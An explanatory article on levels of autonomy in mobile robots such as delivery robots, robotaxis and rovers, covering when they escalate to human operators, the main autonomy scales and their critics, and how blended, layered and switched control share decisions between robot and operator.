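# Levels of Autonomy in Mobile Robots and Escalation to Human Operators

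## The parts of a mobile robot's work and the ways people step in

A mobile robot is a machine that moves through its surroundings under the control of its own software. Robotaxis carry passengers through city traffic, small wheeled robots deliver meals along pavements, rovers explore other planets, and legged robots inspect industrial plants. Most of these robots do most of their work without a person controlling them, but very few do all of it that way. They rely on an operator, a person who supervises, advises or controls one or more robots, usually remotely.

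Mobile robots have human operators because streets, hospitals and craters contain things that no designer anticipated. An exception is a situation that the robot cannot handle, or is not sure it can handle, within its normal operation. Escalation is passing an exception to a person, and a help request is the message used to do so. Intervention is a broader term for any human input that changes what the robot does during a task, whether or not the robot asked for it.

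### Perception, planning and action

Perception turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings. Cameras supply images, and LiDAR measures distance with laser light. The software uses these readings to work out what is nearby and where the robot itself is, the latter being called localisation. Serve Robotics, for example, had more than 2,000 pavement delivery robots at the end of 2025. According to its annual report, *Form 10-K*, its models identify pavement surfaces, junctions, doorways, lifts, traffic signals, obstacles, pedestrians and vehicles, and predict where the moving ones will go next.

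Mobile robots plan at several scales. *MOSAIC* (Oberacker, Richter and colleagues, 2026) describes a software framework that let one operator supervise five legged and wheeled robots in a mock lunar prospecting mission. Each robot first picks an objective, such as a rock to examine. Global navigation then draws a coarse, long-range path from a fixed snapshot of the map, and local navigation refines that path in real time as obstacles and other robots appear. Finally, locomotion software converts the refined path into movements of legs or wheels. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary for automated road vehicles, similarly divides driving into strategic functions (where and when to travel), tactical ones (planning a manoeuvre) and operational ones (steering, accelerating, braking).

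A robot need not have a separate program for each of these functions. *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Serve announced a single learned model, using camera and LiDAR data, to replace its hand-coded navigation rules. Such a design has fewer points where one stage can pass an error to the next, but it probably also makes it harder to tell which function caused a failure.

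A mistake in one part of a robot's work can cause a failure in another. A common way to plan a path is to mark obstacles on a grid and pad each one with a safety margin to keep the robot from scraping it. *Socially-Aware Autonomous Doorway Traversal and Payload Delivery for Emergency Assistance* (2026) reports ten trials in which a robot had to pass an obstacle and go through a door that a person was holding open. In one trial, the obstacle left only a narrow corridor, and the padding spread across the threshold. The map then showed the open doorway as blocked, so the robot could not plan a way through.

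A robot's actions can also cause errors in its perception. *CostNav* (Kim, Seong and colleagues, 2025) tested seven navigation methods on 100 simulated food deliveries each. Three of the methods navigate by comparing the camera's view with stored pictures of a demonstrated route. When the robot left that route to avoid a pedestrian, or turned sharply, the view no longer resembled the pictures, so localisation failed and the robot could not recover. With another method, the robot perceived pedestrians correctly, but its local planner was set to favour forward speed, so it swerved instead of slowing down. In one configuration, this method spoiled the cargo in 29 of 100 runs.

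Some faults arise at the level of the fleet rather than the individual robot. At the end of August 2026, several of Coco's delivery robots bunched together and clogged a Chicago pavement. Coco blamed a deployment error that made them all reroute at once as they left their station, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). Better obstacle detection on each robot would not have prevented that error.

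A help request therefore often gives the operator a symptom rather than its cause. "No path found" may result from a real wall, safety margins added around obstacles on the map, a robot that has lost its position, or a bad instruction from the dispatch system, and each needs a different response.

### From setting goals to lifting the robot

People involve themselves in a robot's work at varying distances from its motors.

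The most distant form of human intervention is setting goals. A person, or a dispatch system they configured, decides that a particular robot should take an order to a particular address. In *MOSAIC*, the operator can add or reprioritise objectives for the whole team without directing robots individually.

Monitoring comes next. A person watches video, maps or status lights and is ready to act. Companies differ in how much they monitor. Serve Robotics has remote supervisors monitor its fleet over mobile links and video. The robotaxi company Waymo states in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its remote staff do not continuously watch any vehicle or set of vehicles, and respond only when the driving software sends a request.

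Those responses are remote assistance, in which a person gives information or advice and the robot's software decides how to act on it. In one example from SAE International, a driverless vehicle meets unannounced roadworks and a remote person supplies a new path around them. In another, a vehicle stops for an object that looks too large to drive over. The assistant sees through the vehicle's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. In both cases the vehicle does all the steering and braking. Waymo's software may also reject the advice.

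In remote driving, or teleoperation, the operator steers and brakes in real time. Under SAE's definition, the remote driver also has the authority to overrule the automated system. SAE avoids the word "teleoperation" because writers use it inconsistently. This inconsistency matters because a company can truthfully say that its staff "assist" vehicles and leave the public unsure whether anyone is driving them remotely. A useful test is whether the operator or the robot decides the next half-metre of movement. The robot's software may still block some movements during remote driving. In *MOSAIC*'s "driver level", the most direct of its three levels of control, background functions can stop a robot from walking into an obstacle, although they never start a movement.

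Physical recovery is the most hands-on form of intervention. A remote operator can't recharge a flat battery or lift a robot back onto its wheels, so a company sends someone. This is much rarer than remote help. Serve put it at fewer than one delivery in 500 as of January 2024, in a filing that Kim and colleagues reproduce. Pedestrians sometimes help too. Rojas cites a study of online videos in which seven pedestrians pushed a stuck delivery robot. Nobody can be sent to recover a robot on Mars, where, as Oberacker and colleagues recall, the rover Spirit became stuck on a slope at an angle that proved fatal in the Martian winter.

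### Supervisory control

Supervisory control is the middle ground between remote control and independent operation. A person sets goals and monitors the machine, while the machine closes the control loop itself: it repeatedly measures the result of an action, compares it with the intended result and corrects the difference. A delivery robot holding its course along a kerb does this many times a second, while its supervisor may attend to it every few minutes.

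Thomas Sheridan, one of the engineers who developed the idea, lists six functions of the supervisor in a summary on the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) website. The supervisor plans, programs the machine, monitors it, diagnoses problems, intervenes if necessary and learns from experience. Most statistics measure intervention, which is only one of the six. Diagnosis is easy to overlook and can be the slowest part, because an operator who opens a help request must first find out what has happened.

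Remote assistance is a form of supervisory control, because the machine still runs its own control loop. During remote driving, the operator closes that loop instead, and supervisory control resumes when the operator returns control of the motion to the machine.

Researchers at a workshop on supervisory control concluded, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, that such systems can never be completely closed, however good the machine is, because the supervisor must be able to set subgoals. That is partly a matter of definition, but the *MOSAIC* mission gives a practical example. One of its robots could find rocks by itself and propose them as targets, but its cameras could not establish whether a rock was scientifically interesting, so the operator made that judgment.

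### The operational design domain

How often a robot needs help depends heavily on where its makers let it go. Its operational design domain is the set of places and conditions in which they designed it to work without human control. SAE International lists weather, geography, time of day and road features among the possible limits. It gives the example of a lorry that may collect parts from one port and take them by one prescribed route to a warehouse 30 miles away, only in daytime. SAE defined the term for road vehicles, but Serve uses nearly the same one for robots on pavements.

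A robot looks more capable in a narrow domain than in a wide one because its makers have excluded the hard cases. Exceptions can still occur inside the domain, as the unannounced roadworks in SAE's example do. Not every change in conditions puts a robot outside its domain. SAE describes a motorway system that requires visible lane lines but continues through a short faded stretch by following its map or the car ahead. It requests human help only when the lines stay hidden for longer.

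### A delivery robot meets a blocked pavement

In an invented example, a six-wheeled robot is carrying a hot meal at walking pace to a customer 900 metres away. Its operational design domain covers the pavements and signalled crossings of one district but excludes the roadway. Two-thirds of the way there, builders have put a skip and plastic barriers across the full width of the pavement. Pedestrians are getting past by stepping down a dropped kerb, walking about six metres along the edge of the road and returning to the pavement beyond the barriers. An operator in a control room looks after this robot and several others.

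The robot's sensors pick up the barriers, and its local planner finds no gap. It now has several choices.

The robot can replan by going back to the last crossing and using the opposite pavement, which adds 400 metres, or about five minutes. It needs no help to do this, but the detour is wasted if the way isn't shut, for example if the "barrier" is a bin bag or the map's safety margin has closed a gap the robot could fit through.

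A food delivery robot can wait when its path is blocked. This works if the obstacle will move on its own, like an unloading van or a crowd at a bus stop, but not if it is a skip. It is hard to tell the two kinds of obstacle apart, and the food gets cold while the robot waits.

The robot can ask an operator for help. If it sends a camera image with the request, the operator can see at a glance that people are walking round, which the software may have missed. Asking takes some of the operator's attention and causes a delay of unknown length.

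If an operator answers, the robot can easily obey an instruction such as "Use the other pavement." But "Follow the pedestrians" would take it into the roadway, outside its domain, and the operator may not be able to see a cyclist coming up behind the skip. The robot therefore needs a way to check the instructions it obeys. Serve Robotics designs its robots to override a remote supervisor's command and brake if the supervisor unintentionally puts them at risk of collision.

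Finally, the robot can stop and stay stopped. For a road vehicle, this would be the minimal risk condition, a stable halt when a trip cannot or should not continue. On a pavement, the spot that looks safest may be the wrong place to stop. For example, a robot parked at a dropped kerb blocks the only way round for someone in a wheelchair.

### Why companies avoid both extremes

A robot that never needed to ask for help would have to handle skips, bin bags, cyclists and many rarer things. Each takes engineering and testing, and the rarer the case, the less often that work is useful. Serve Robotics tells its investors that fully autonomous machines which are safe without any human intervention take substantially more time and capital to develop than mostly automated ones with occasional human support, especially when safety-critical decisions are involved. Serve's business depends on the mostly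 automated approach, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the reasoning is sound.

Constant control fails for a different reason. It needs one operator for each robot, so the company pays an office worker instead of a courier. Oberacker and colleagues write that as a manually controlled team grows, either the number of operators grows with it or robots stand idle waiting for input. Constant control also needs a fast radio link that almost never drops. People also make mistakes, so Serve holds that robots relying mainly on human oversight cannot reach the highest levels of safety.

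Serve holds that human support is most valuable for high-consequence decisions, but that humans are too fallible for safety to depend on them. Its solution is to let a person make the decision while the robot can refuse a dangerous order. This works as long as the robot can recognise that the order is dangerous.

### How much alone, and how well

It is tempting to read a low rate of human help as a sign of a good robot. The share of its work that a robot does alone and the quality of that work are separate quantities, and they can move in opposite directions. The simulated deliveries of Kim and colleagues show how far apart they can be. Each of the 100 runs per method ended in one of four ways:

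| Navigation method | Needed physical recovery | Ran out of time | Arrived with spoiled food | Delivered properly and on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NavDP | 9% | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| CANVAS | 20% | 0% | 10% | 70% |
| Nav2 with GPS | 22% | 3% | 29% | 46% |
| ViNT | 36% | 54% | 0% | 10% |

NavDP barely moved, so it needed the least recovery and delivered nothing. CANVAS performed best at deliveries among the seven systems, though it needed recovery more than twice as often as NavDP. The benchmark counts a recovery only when collisions tip the robot over or damage it beyond a set limit. On a real street, many of NavDP's stranded robots would also have had to call for help, so NavDP appears independent partly because the benchmark leaves those cases out. In a trial on a physical robot, CANVAS made 63% of its deliveries on time, which supports its benchmark result, but the trial covered only eight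 runs.

Figures from working fleets need the same care. Rojas reports that after two years of commercial service in Seoul, Woowa Brothers' Baemin delivery robots covered 99.2% of their distance without human intervention. That is a strong result on the first quantity, but it doesn't show how many meals arrived late or where on the route the other 0.8% was. On a one-kilometre trip, 0.8% is eight metres, about the width of a street that the robot has to cross.

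In the *MOSAIC* mission, a team of five robots worked without operator control for 86% of its operating time, a share called the autonomy ratio. The team completed 82.3% of its assigned tasks, even though one robot failed completely during the mission.

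## Scales for ranking autonomy

An autonomy scale places a robot, or one of its functions, on an ordered list from full human control to none, whereas an autonomy ratio measures what happened on one occasion. Researchers, standards bodies and armed forces have drawn up many such scales without agreeing on what they were ranking. CNA (2017), a US defence research organisation, noted that autonomy had no universally accepted definition. Five scales come up often in work on mobile robots, and each ranks something slightly different.

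### Ten ways to share a decision

The oldest of the five comes from underwater work. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) reviews how a person can control the arms and sensors of a remote submersible with a computer's help. Its ten levels, slightly shortened, are:

1. The human does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
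2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the human need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the human may or may not carry it out.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the human in plenty of time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always tells the human what it did.
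8. The computer does the whole job and tells the human only if asked.
9. The computer does the whole job and tells the human only if it decides that the human should know.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the human.

The list set out design options. A designer picks a level for a particular decision, so one machine can have many levels. Levels up to 6 differ mainly in who chooses the action, and those from 7 up differ mainly in what the human is told about it. No single level describes a robot that works alone until it gets stuck and then asks for help, so its designer needs one level for ordinary travel and another for requests for help.

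Later writers usually condensed the original three-page table, and many applied it to whole machines. Sheridan said in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

### Separate levels for separate functions

In the same year, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaced the single list with a separate level for each of four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Designers could use the model to decide which functions to automate and how far. In a delivery robot, the stages correspond roughly to running the cameras, recognising a barrier, choosing a way round it and turning the wheels.

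The designer starts with a provisional level for each stage and then considers how it will affect the operator. The most important effects are mental workload, situation awareness (the operator's grasp of what is around the robot, what it means and what will happen next), complacency and loss of skill. The designer then weighs how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be.

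Developers can also use such levels to describe what they have built. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2019 survey with 129 respondents. Respondents answered the questions about autonomy separately for each autonomous component, such as vision-based navigation or health monitoring, so they could report several levels for one project.

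Jenay Beer, Arthur Fisk and Wendy Rogers proposed a scale for robots that work around people in *Toward a Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2014). Its ten levels are manual operation, teleoperation, assisted teleoperation, batch processing, decision support, shared control with human initiative, shared control with robot initiative, executive control, supervisory control and full autonomy. According to the summary by Yang, Patel and colleagues in *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), each level corresponds to the robot's abilities to sense, plan and act, and whoever sets the level should consider the task's complexity and risk. Researchers and designers can use the scale to study how autonomy affects a robot's users.

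The two kinds of shared control matter most for escalation. In both, the robot senses, plans and acts. With human initiative, a person watches and steps in if they see trouble, while with robot initiative, the robot prompts the person when it has difficulty. Under executive control, the person only supplies a goal, such as a destination. Under "supervisory control", the robot does everything while a person continuously monitors it and can override it, which is a narrower meaning than the term has in most engineering.

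### Adding the mission and the surroundings

None of these three scales accounts for how difficult the task or the environment is. A robot that crosses an empty car park alone can have the same level as one that crosses a crowded market alone.

Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) is a framework for ranking autonomy on three axes. Mission complexity includes the number of subtasks and the coordination they need. Environmental complexity covers terrain, moving objects, weather and radio conditions. Human independence covers how often and for how long the robot needs people, and how much work it gives them. A working group that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up in 2003 developed the framework so that government agencies and their suppliers could specify and compare unmanned vehicles in common terms.

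An evaluator scores the robot on measures under each of the three axes, for a stated mission and environment. The evaluator can then combine the scores into a single summary level from 0 (remote control) to 10. This level is convenient but less informative than the three separate scores. It also depends on how the evaluator weights the axes, so two evaluators can agree on every measurement and still reach different levels.

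### Where SAE Level 4 leaves room for remote assistance

SAE International's six levels rank driving automation by how driving is divided between a person and an automated system. A level applies to a feature of a road vehicle while that feature is engaged, and it depends on the roles the maker designed for the person and the system. SAE International says the levels' purposes include clarifying what the human driver has to do and helping legislators and regulators define the scope of their rules.

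At Level 0, the driver does all the sustained driving. At Level 1 the system helps control steering or speed, and at Level 2 it helps control both, but the driver must supervise continually. From Level 3 upwards, the system does all the driving while engaged. A Level 3 system still needs a person to take over after an alert or an evident malfunction. A Level 4 system can reach a minimal risk condition without anyone taking over, within its operational design domain. A Level 5 system can drive in all conditions that a human can.

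A Level 4 vehicle must drive itself and, if it can't continue, stop safely by itself, but it may need advice to finish a trip. A robotaxi that stops behind a badly parked lorry and waits for a remote assistant to suggest a path still meets the definition, because its own software does the driving throughout. A vehicle can be Level 4 whether it asks for help once a year or in every street.

SAE International's 2021 revision added separate definitions of remote assistance and remote driving, and clarified that a Level 4 system may issue some alerts to people on board. The September 2026 revision gives short descriptions of the levels, in which Level 4 means "human driving not needed to mitigate risk" and Level 5 means human driving is "not needed". The Level 4 wording leaves open the possibility that someone will drive for another reason, such as clearing a blocked junction. SAE warns that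 these descriptions do not replace the full definitions.

A level applies only to the feature in use, so a robotaxi does not operate at Level 4 while a remote driver steers it. If a design depends on a remote person taking over the driving to keep the vehicle safe, that person is the fallback, and the design is Level 3.

### The delivery robot on each scale

The six-wheeled robot that came to a skip and barriers on its way to a customer can be placed on all five scales, although SAE's levels cover motor vehicles on roads and so fit a pavement robot only by analogy. Suppose the robot proposes using the opposite pavement and waits for approval. In a variant, the operator steers it past the barriers by hand.

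| Scale | Travelling on clear pavement | Asking to use the other pavement | Steered by the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 8 or 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | High at all four stages | High for acquiring information and acting, lower for analysis and decision | Low except for acquiring information |
| Beer, Fisk and Rogers | Executive control | Shared control with robot initiative | Teleoperation |
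| SAE, by analogy | 4 | 4 | 0 |

ALFUS does not fit into these columns because an evaluator scores the mission as a whole. The delivery is a simple mission because it involves one robot, one parcel and one address. Its surroundings are fairly complex, with pedestrians, crossings and unannounced building work. Human independence is high if the robot asks for help only once in 900 metres, at the skip.

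The two scales' rankings differ most while the robot waits for approval, though both are correct. The robot is one level below the top on SAE's scale because it still controls its own movement and can stop safely, but only halfway up Sheridan and Verplank's because a person makes the final choice.

A change in how the company runs the robot can also alter its rating on one scale but not another. If the company restricts the robot to wide, quiet pavements, help requests will probably become rarer. The robot would then rate higher on ALFUS for human independence and lower for environmental complexity, while its SAE level would stay the same. If the company instead lets the robot announce its detour and set off unless the operator objects within ten seconds, the operator's job changes from approving to vetoing. This moves the robot from 5 to 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale but leaves its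 SAE level unchanged.

### The case against levels

In its 2012 report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, recommended giving up levels of autonomy altogether. Its task force had reviewed many studies of these levels that the Department of Defense had funded, and found that they gave designers little help. The board wanted the armed forces to use more autonomy, so it was not objecting to the technology itself.

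Its main argument is that a single number hides differences between functions. A mission needs several functions at once, and a person may handle some while the computer handles others, so a system can be at more than one level simultaneously. In the table above, for example, the delivery robot does not choose a route while it waits, but it still runs its own sensors and brakes.

A robot's level of autonomy also shifts during a task. The Defense Science Board objected to the idea that designers can build a class of vehicles to work at one level for an entire mission. It observed that most work on autonomy had gone into the routine middle of missions, such as following a planned route, and saw unused opportunities for autonomy in starting and finishing missions and in adapting to new information. A label based on the routine part would overstate how independent the machine is when something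 changes. Some control systems make the shifts explicit. *MOSAIC*'s three levels of control, for example, are modes that an operator can choose between.

The board worried most about how levels affected engineering. When programmes used them as a roadmap, developers concentrated on moving the machine up the list and neglected how it would work with its operator. The board thought this produced specific automatic functions without overall resilience. It based this judgement on a review of studies and fielded systems. It is hard to say how much of the trouble levels caused, and the board also blamed rushed wartime deployment.

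Its proposed replacement has three views of a design. The first shows which functions the computer performs for people at each rank, from the operator of a single vehicle to the commander of a mission. The second shows how the division of work changes during the mission. The third covers trade-offs, such as a planner that works efficiently but has difficulty abandoning a wrong plan. Three years later, Bornstein (2015) still presented this framework to industry in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*.

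Viewing autonomy by rank would suit a delivery company because it covers fleet coordination. Each of Coco's robots in the Chicago jam could have had a high level of autonomy.

Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* cites a 2013 US aviation report on several airlines that had trained pilots to use a strict hierarchy of automation levels. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other aids separately, and the possible combinations do not form a hierarchy. Experience led the airlines to drop the rigid levels and let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. If a robot's operator can take over route choice, speed or steering separately, those combinations probably do not form a hierarchy either.

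Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether levels predict anything in skilled work. Supporters expect more automation to improve routine performance and reduce workload, but also to reduce awareness and slow recovery when the automation fails. A much-cited analysis of 18 experiments supported this pattern, but only four included participants who were not students. Jamieson and Skraaning took those four and added their own simulator study of licensed nuclear plant operators. Of the 15 correlations they list between the degree of automation and some outcome, 12 are zero.

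That result is weaker than it looks because the method counts a difference only if it is statistically significant, and small experiments with professionals often miss real effects. The nuclear study also found a large effect of automation on situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that levels may give valid predictions for simple work. Their evidence gives good reason to doubt that a result from students doing laboratory tasks will hold for experienced operators supervising robots in a control room.

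The remaining objection is that a level may describe what a system is designed to do, not how well it performs. This applies especially to SAE's scale. SAE International defines a role by what the design expects of someone, whatever they actually do, so a driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. Similarly, a Level 4 feature that stops at every puddle is still Level 4. SAE International also states that its document is not a safety standard. A company could give the same level to robots using CANVAS and NavDP, even though the two performed very differently in Kim and colleagues' simulated deliveries. Intervention rates come closer to measuring performance, though they also have problems.

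### The case for keeping them

David Kaber, a human factors researcher, shares several of these criticisms but wants to keep levels. Jamieson and Skraaning report his view that levels are convenient, that nobody has offered designers a better substitute, and that finer levels could improve predictions. They reply that decades of weak predictions point to a faulty concept that more detail won't fix, and that a lack of alternatives is no reason to keep it.

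Some experimental evidence supports Kaber's side. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, had 30 people do a simulated control task at different levels of automation, with occasional automation failures. While the automation worked, people performed best when the computer carried out the actions. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. A designer who considered only normal operation would therefore choose the wrong level. The experiment also suggests that the useful information is which function the computer performs, which favours a separate level for each function over a single number.

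Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends that version. He argues that designers can use the trade-off between the benefits and costs of more automation, and that both simplifying and elaborating the model can answer some of Kaber's concerns. Endsley, in *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, also treats the level as one design choice alongside which function to automate and when. She describes a conundrum in which operators become less likely to notice critical information and be able to take over as automation becomes more reliable and extensive. In a robot fleet, a higher level can therefore make each remaining help request harder to answer.

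SAE never meant its levels to predict an operator's workload, so the case for them is different. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a report for the standard's tenth anniversary, argues that the standard gave engineers a common vocabulary and later expanded to recognise human roles in driving automation. Its definitions of remote assistance and remote driving are good evidence of that expansion. Engineers, lawyers and insurers need to know whether a design relies on someone to take over, which distinguishes Level 3 from Level 4. The levels are worth keeping for that purpose, but they are a poor basis for deciding how an operator and a robot should work together, or for judging which of two robots is better.

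### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Recent authors have continued to create scales as well as alternatives to them. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, adapts the vehicle levels into a scale from L0 to L5 for robots and software agents in general. An L3 agent works alone in some conditions and decides when to hand control back to a person. An L4 agent has continuous autonomy within constraints, though a person can override it. The delivery robot fits L3 when it asks about the skip and L4 while it travels, so its maker could honestly advertise a Level 4 robot under SAE's definitions that is partly L3 under Mirsky's. (Mirsky also lists ten levels as those of Beer, Fisk and Rogers, but the names are from Endsley and Kaber's 1999 scale.)

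A companion scale ranks how an agent may disobey. A robot that refuses an unsafe instruction, as a guide dog refuses to cross in front of a car, shows L2 disobedience. At L3, it can take control from the person for a limited time. The scale covers behavior that SAE's levels leave out, such as the ability of Serve's robots to brake against a supervisor's command. SAE International excludes momentary emergency braking because such braking does not perform the driving task on a sustained basis.

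In *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft*, Baker, Wojcik and Phillips (2025) use "level" to mean a layer of the machine. They had previously defined levels of autonomy for whole spacecraft, but here they treat autonomy as a continuous scale and propose building it into every layer, from the complete system down to its components. For example, a solar panel's control loop already turns the panel when the current drops. An outer loop would decide what the panel should be doing. In a delivery robot, a wheel controller could deal with a slipping tyre without involving the route planner or an operator. This approach helps engineers decide where to handle a fault, but it doesn't give regulators a category for the robot.

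Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, treat autonomy as one of five dimensions to evaluate separately, along with interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time. They focus mainly on software agents, but like ALFUS, they separate independence from other qualities.

Yang and colleagues tested whether a robot's autonomy is what matters most to the person it serves. They showed 21 people a video of a household robot and asked how much control they would feel over four versions of it. Having a third party program or operate the robot lowered that feeling by about 2.0 points on a five-point scale, while having the robot act autonomously lowered it by about 0.9. The two effects overlapped, so a fully autonomous robot programmed by its manufacturer scored about as low as one driven by a remote professional, even though every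 scale described here puts those two robots near opposite ends. The sample was small and recruited at one university, and the participants only imagined using the robots.

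## Sharing and switching control between robot and operator

An autonomy scale can describe who decides what, but a robot also needs a way to move decisions between its software and its operator while it works. Designers have three main ways to divide control, and one robot can use all three. Layered control gives the software and the operator different kinds of decisions. Blended control combines their commands to the same motors, while switched control lets only one of them command the motors at a time.

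### Layered control

With layered control, the operator chooses the level at which to intervene. At the mission level they change the robot's objectives, at the task level they change how it pursues one of them, and at the driving level they move it directly. When the delivery robot stopped at the skip, for example, its operator could have given the delivery to another robot, sent this one to a point on the opposite pavement, or steered it there by hand. Lower levels offer finer control but require more attention. The layers below the chosen one keep working, so an operator who picks a point on the opposite pavement can leave the robot to avoid pedestrians itself.

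*AURA* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a layered system for pavement robots. It argues that sharing control of the wheels with software is tiring on a long delivery because the person has to react as fast as the software does. The robot normally follows GPS waypoints. If GPS fails or the robot meets something it cannot handle, a person can type an instruction, draw a rough path on the live video, or set an arrow for speed and direction, and the software works out the trajectory. The paper calls this mode "takeover", but it is closer to remote assistance than to remote driving.

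Each instruction in AURA expires after a set time. In one of the team's tests, a stripped-down version of the software planned worse with a four-second-old instruction than with none at all, which supports that choice.

People operated the AURA robot for 1.73% of the time on 16 pavement routes totalling about 2.8 km. The figure for the best of three comparison systems was 9.74%. Ma and colleagues also report about 17 emergency interventions per 100 metres, but the unit is probably wrong. At walking pace, each intervention would have lasted only a small fraction of a second to fit within 1.73% of the time.

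### Blended control

In blended control, both sides issue a command and the software takes a weighted average:

u = αu_human + (1 − α)u_robot

Here u is the command sent to the motors, such as a speed and a turning rate, and α is the operator's share of control, between 0 and 1. Suppose the operator asks for 1.0 m/s and a left turn of 0.2 rad/s, while the robot's planner outputs 0.6 m/s and a left turn of 0.4 rad/s. With α at 0.75, the robot moves at 0.9 m/s and turns left at 0.25 rad/s, which is closer to the operator's command than to the planner's.

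Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, notes that powered wheelchair researchers have widely adopted this formula, and that much of the literature concerns how to choose the weight. Designers have based the weight on the robot's confidence in its path, the operator's reliability and the smoothness of the ride, among other things.

The formula can fail badly when the operator and the planner choose different ways round an obstacle. For example, suppose a robot 0.6 metres wide is approaching a litter bin 0.8 metres wide in the middle of a broad pavement. The robot's centre must pass at least 0.7 metres from the bin's centre. The operator's path passes one metre to the left and the planner's passes one metre to the right, so both are safe. If the software blends them, giving the operator's path a weight of α, the robot passes 2α − 1 metres to the left of the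 bin's centre. With equal weights, this distance is zero and the robot drives straight into the bin. With α at 0.8, it passes 0.6 metres to the left and clips the side. The robot clears the bin only if either the operator or the planner has at least 85% of the weight.

This happens because the safe paths form two separate groups, one on each side of the bin, and averaging a path from each group can produce one that hits the bin. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes the same failure in remotely operated robot arms and notes that linear blending remains one of the most widely used methods. Checking the blended path for collisions before the robot follows it would catch the error, but designers have often omitted this check. Only two of four path-blending schemes cited in *HI-DWA* (2022) had proper collision detection for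 the blended path.

A collision check stops the robot from hitting the bin but does not get it past. Trautman attributes this failure to the planner choosing a single best path before it considers the operator's command. In the bin example, the planner has already discarded the left-hand path that the operator wants. He proposes that the robot keep several candidate paths, each with a probability, and choose the one that best combines safety, efficiency and agreement with the operator. Steering left then makes the robot more likely to choose the left-hand path.

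Trautman also proves that linear blending is a special case of this method, in which the robot's preferences have a single peak and the software takes the operator's input literally. The operator's weight is then α = σ/(σ + γ), where σ measures how spread out the robot's preferences are and γ measures how loosely the robot follows the operator's command. The operator therefore gets more weight when the robot's path is less certain. A single peak is a reasonable assumption on an open pavement, but not in front of a bin that the robot could pass on either side.

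In safeguarding, a simpler arrangement, the operator has full control until the robot detects a hazard and overrides them. According to *HI-DWA*, engineers used it in lunar rovers and later in many other mobile robots. The braking override on Serve's delivery robots works similarly. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) criticises safeguarding as intrusive and instead blends the operator's and robot's commands smoothly. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) notes that people prefer to keep control and may reject commands that differ greatly from their own. Near a kerb or a cyclist, though, an abrupt override is probably better than a smooth compromise.

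### Switched control

If α can only be 0 or 1, the robot's and operator's commands are no longer blended, and control switches between the two. This removes the averaging problem but makes the moment of switching the risky part.

Either the operator or the robot can start a handover. An operator may see the robot heading for wet concrete and take the controls, or the robot may reach something it cannot handle and request help. Autonomous control can resume when the operator releases the controls, or automatically after a set time or event.

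Switching control is most dangerous when the robot and the operator each believe the other is driving. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) treats every intervention as temporary and holds that users must be able to see clearly whether the automation has resumed. The design should keep them from forgetting to switch it back on or wrongly assuming that they have. For a robot, this means that exactly one side has control at any time, the operator's screen shows which side that is, and control transfers only after the receiving side confirms it.

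The side taking control also has to be ready. An operator needs a current view of the surroundings and must know the robot's speed and steering angle before their first command takes effect. Software taking control back has to work out where the robot is and make a new plan, because its old plan started from a different position. The simulated delivery robots lost their position after swerving off a familiar route, and the same may happen to one that an operator drives around a skip before handing back control.

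The robot must also stay safe during a handover. On a wide pavement it can stand still until the side taking over is ready, but halfway over a crossing it may have to finish crossing first. Where the operator returns control matters for the same reason. *Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (2026) describes road tests in which a safety operator who took over guided the robot to a safe position before returning control.

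### How MOSAIC allocates work

MOSAIC, the software one operator used to supervise a team of robots in a mock lunar mission, combines layers with switching. Its basic unit is the point of interest, a location on the shared map and the result the mission needs there. Depending on which of five types the point is, a robot must move to it, explore around it by turning on the spot in four quarter-turns, inspect a possible rock, measure the ground, or measure a rock. Each robot converts the point into its own sequence of actions, so a legged robot and a wheeled one can complete the same kind of measurement differently.

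The robots divide the points among themselves by scoring them. For each unclaimed point, a robot adds up weighted terms:

utility = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

A robot scores each point by adding a reward if the type of point suits it and subtracting for distance, path length and battery use. It first makes a quick, optimistic estimate from the straight-line distance. It then drops any point that has a negative score or that another robot has scored higher, and calculates the actual path and battery use only for the rest.

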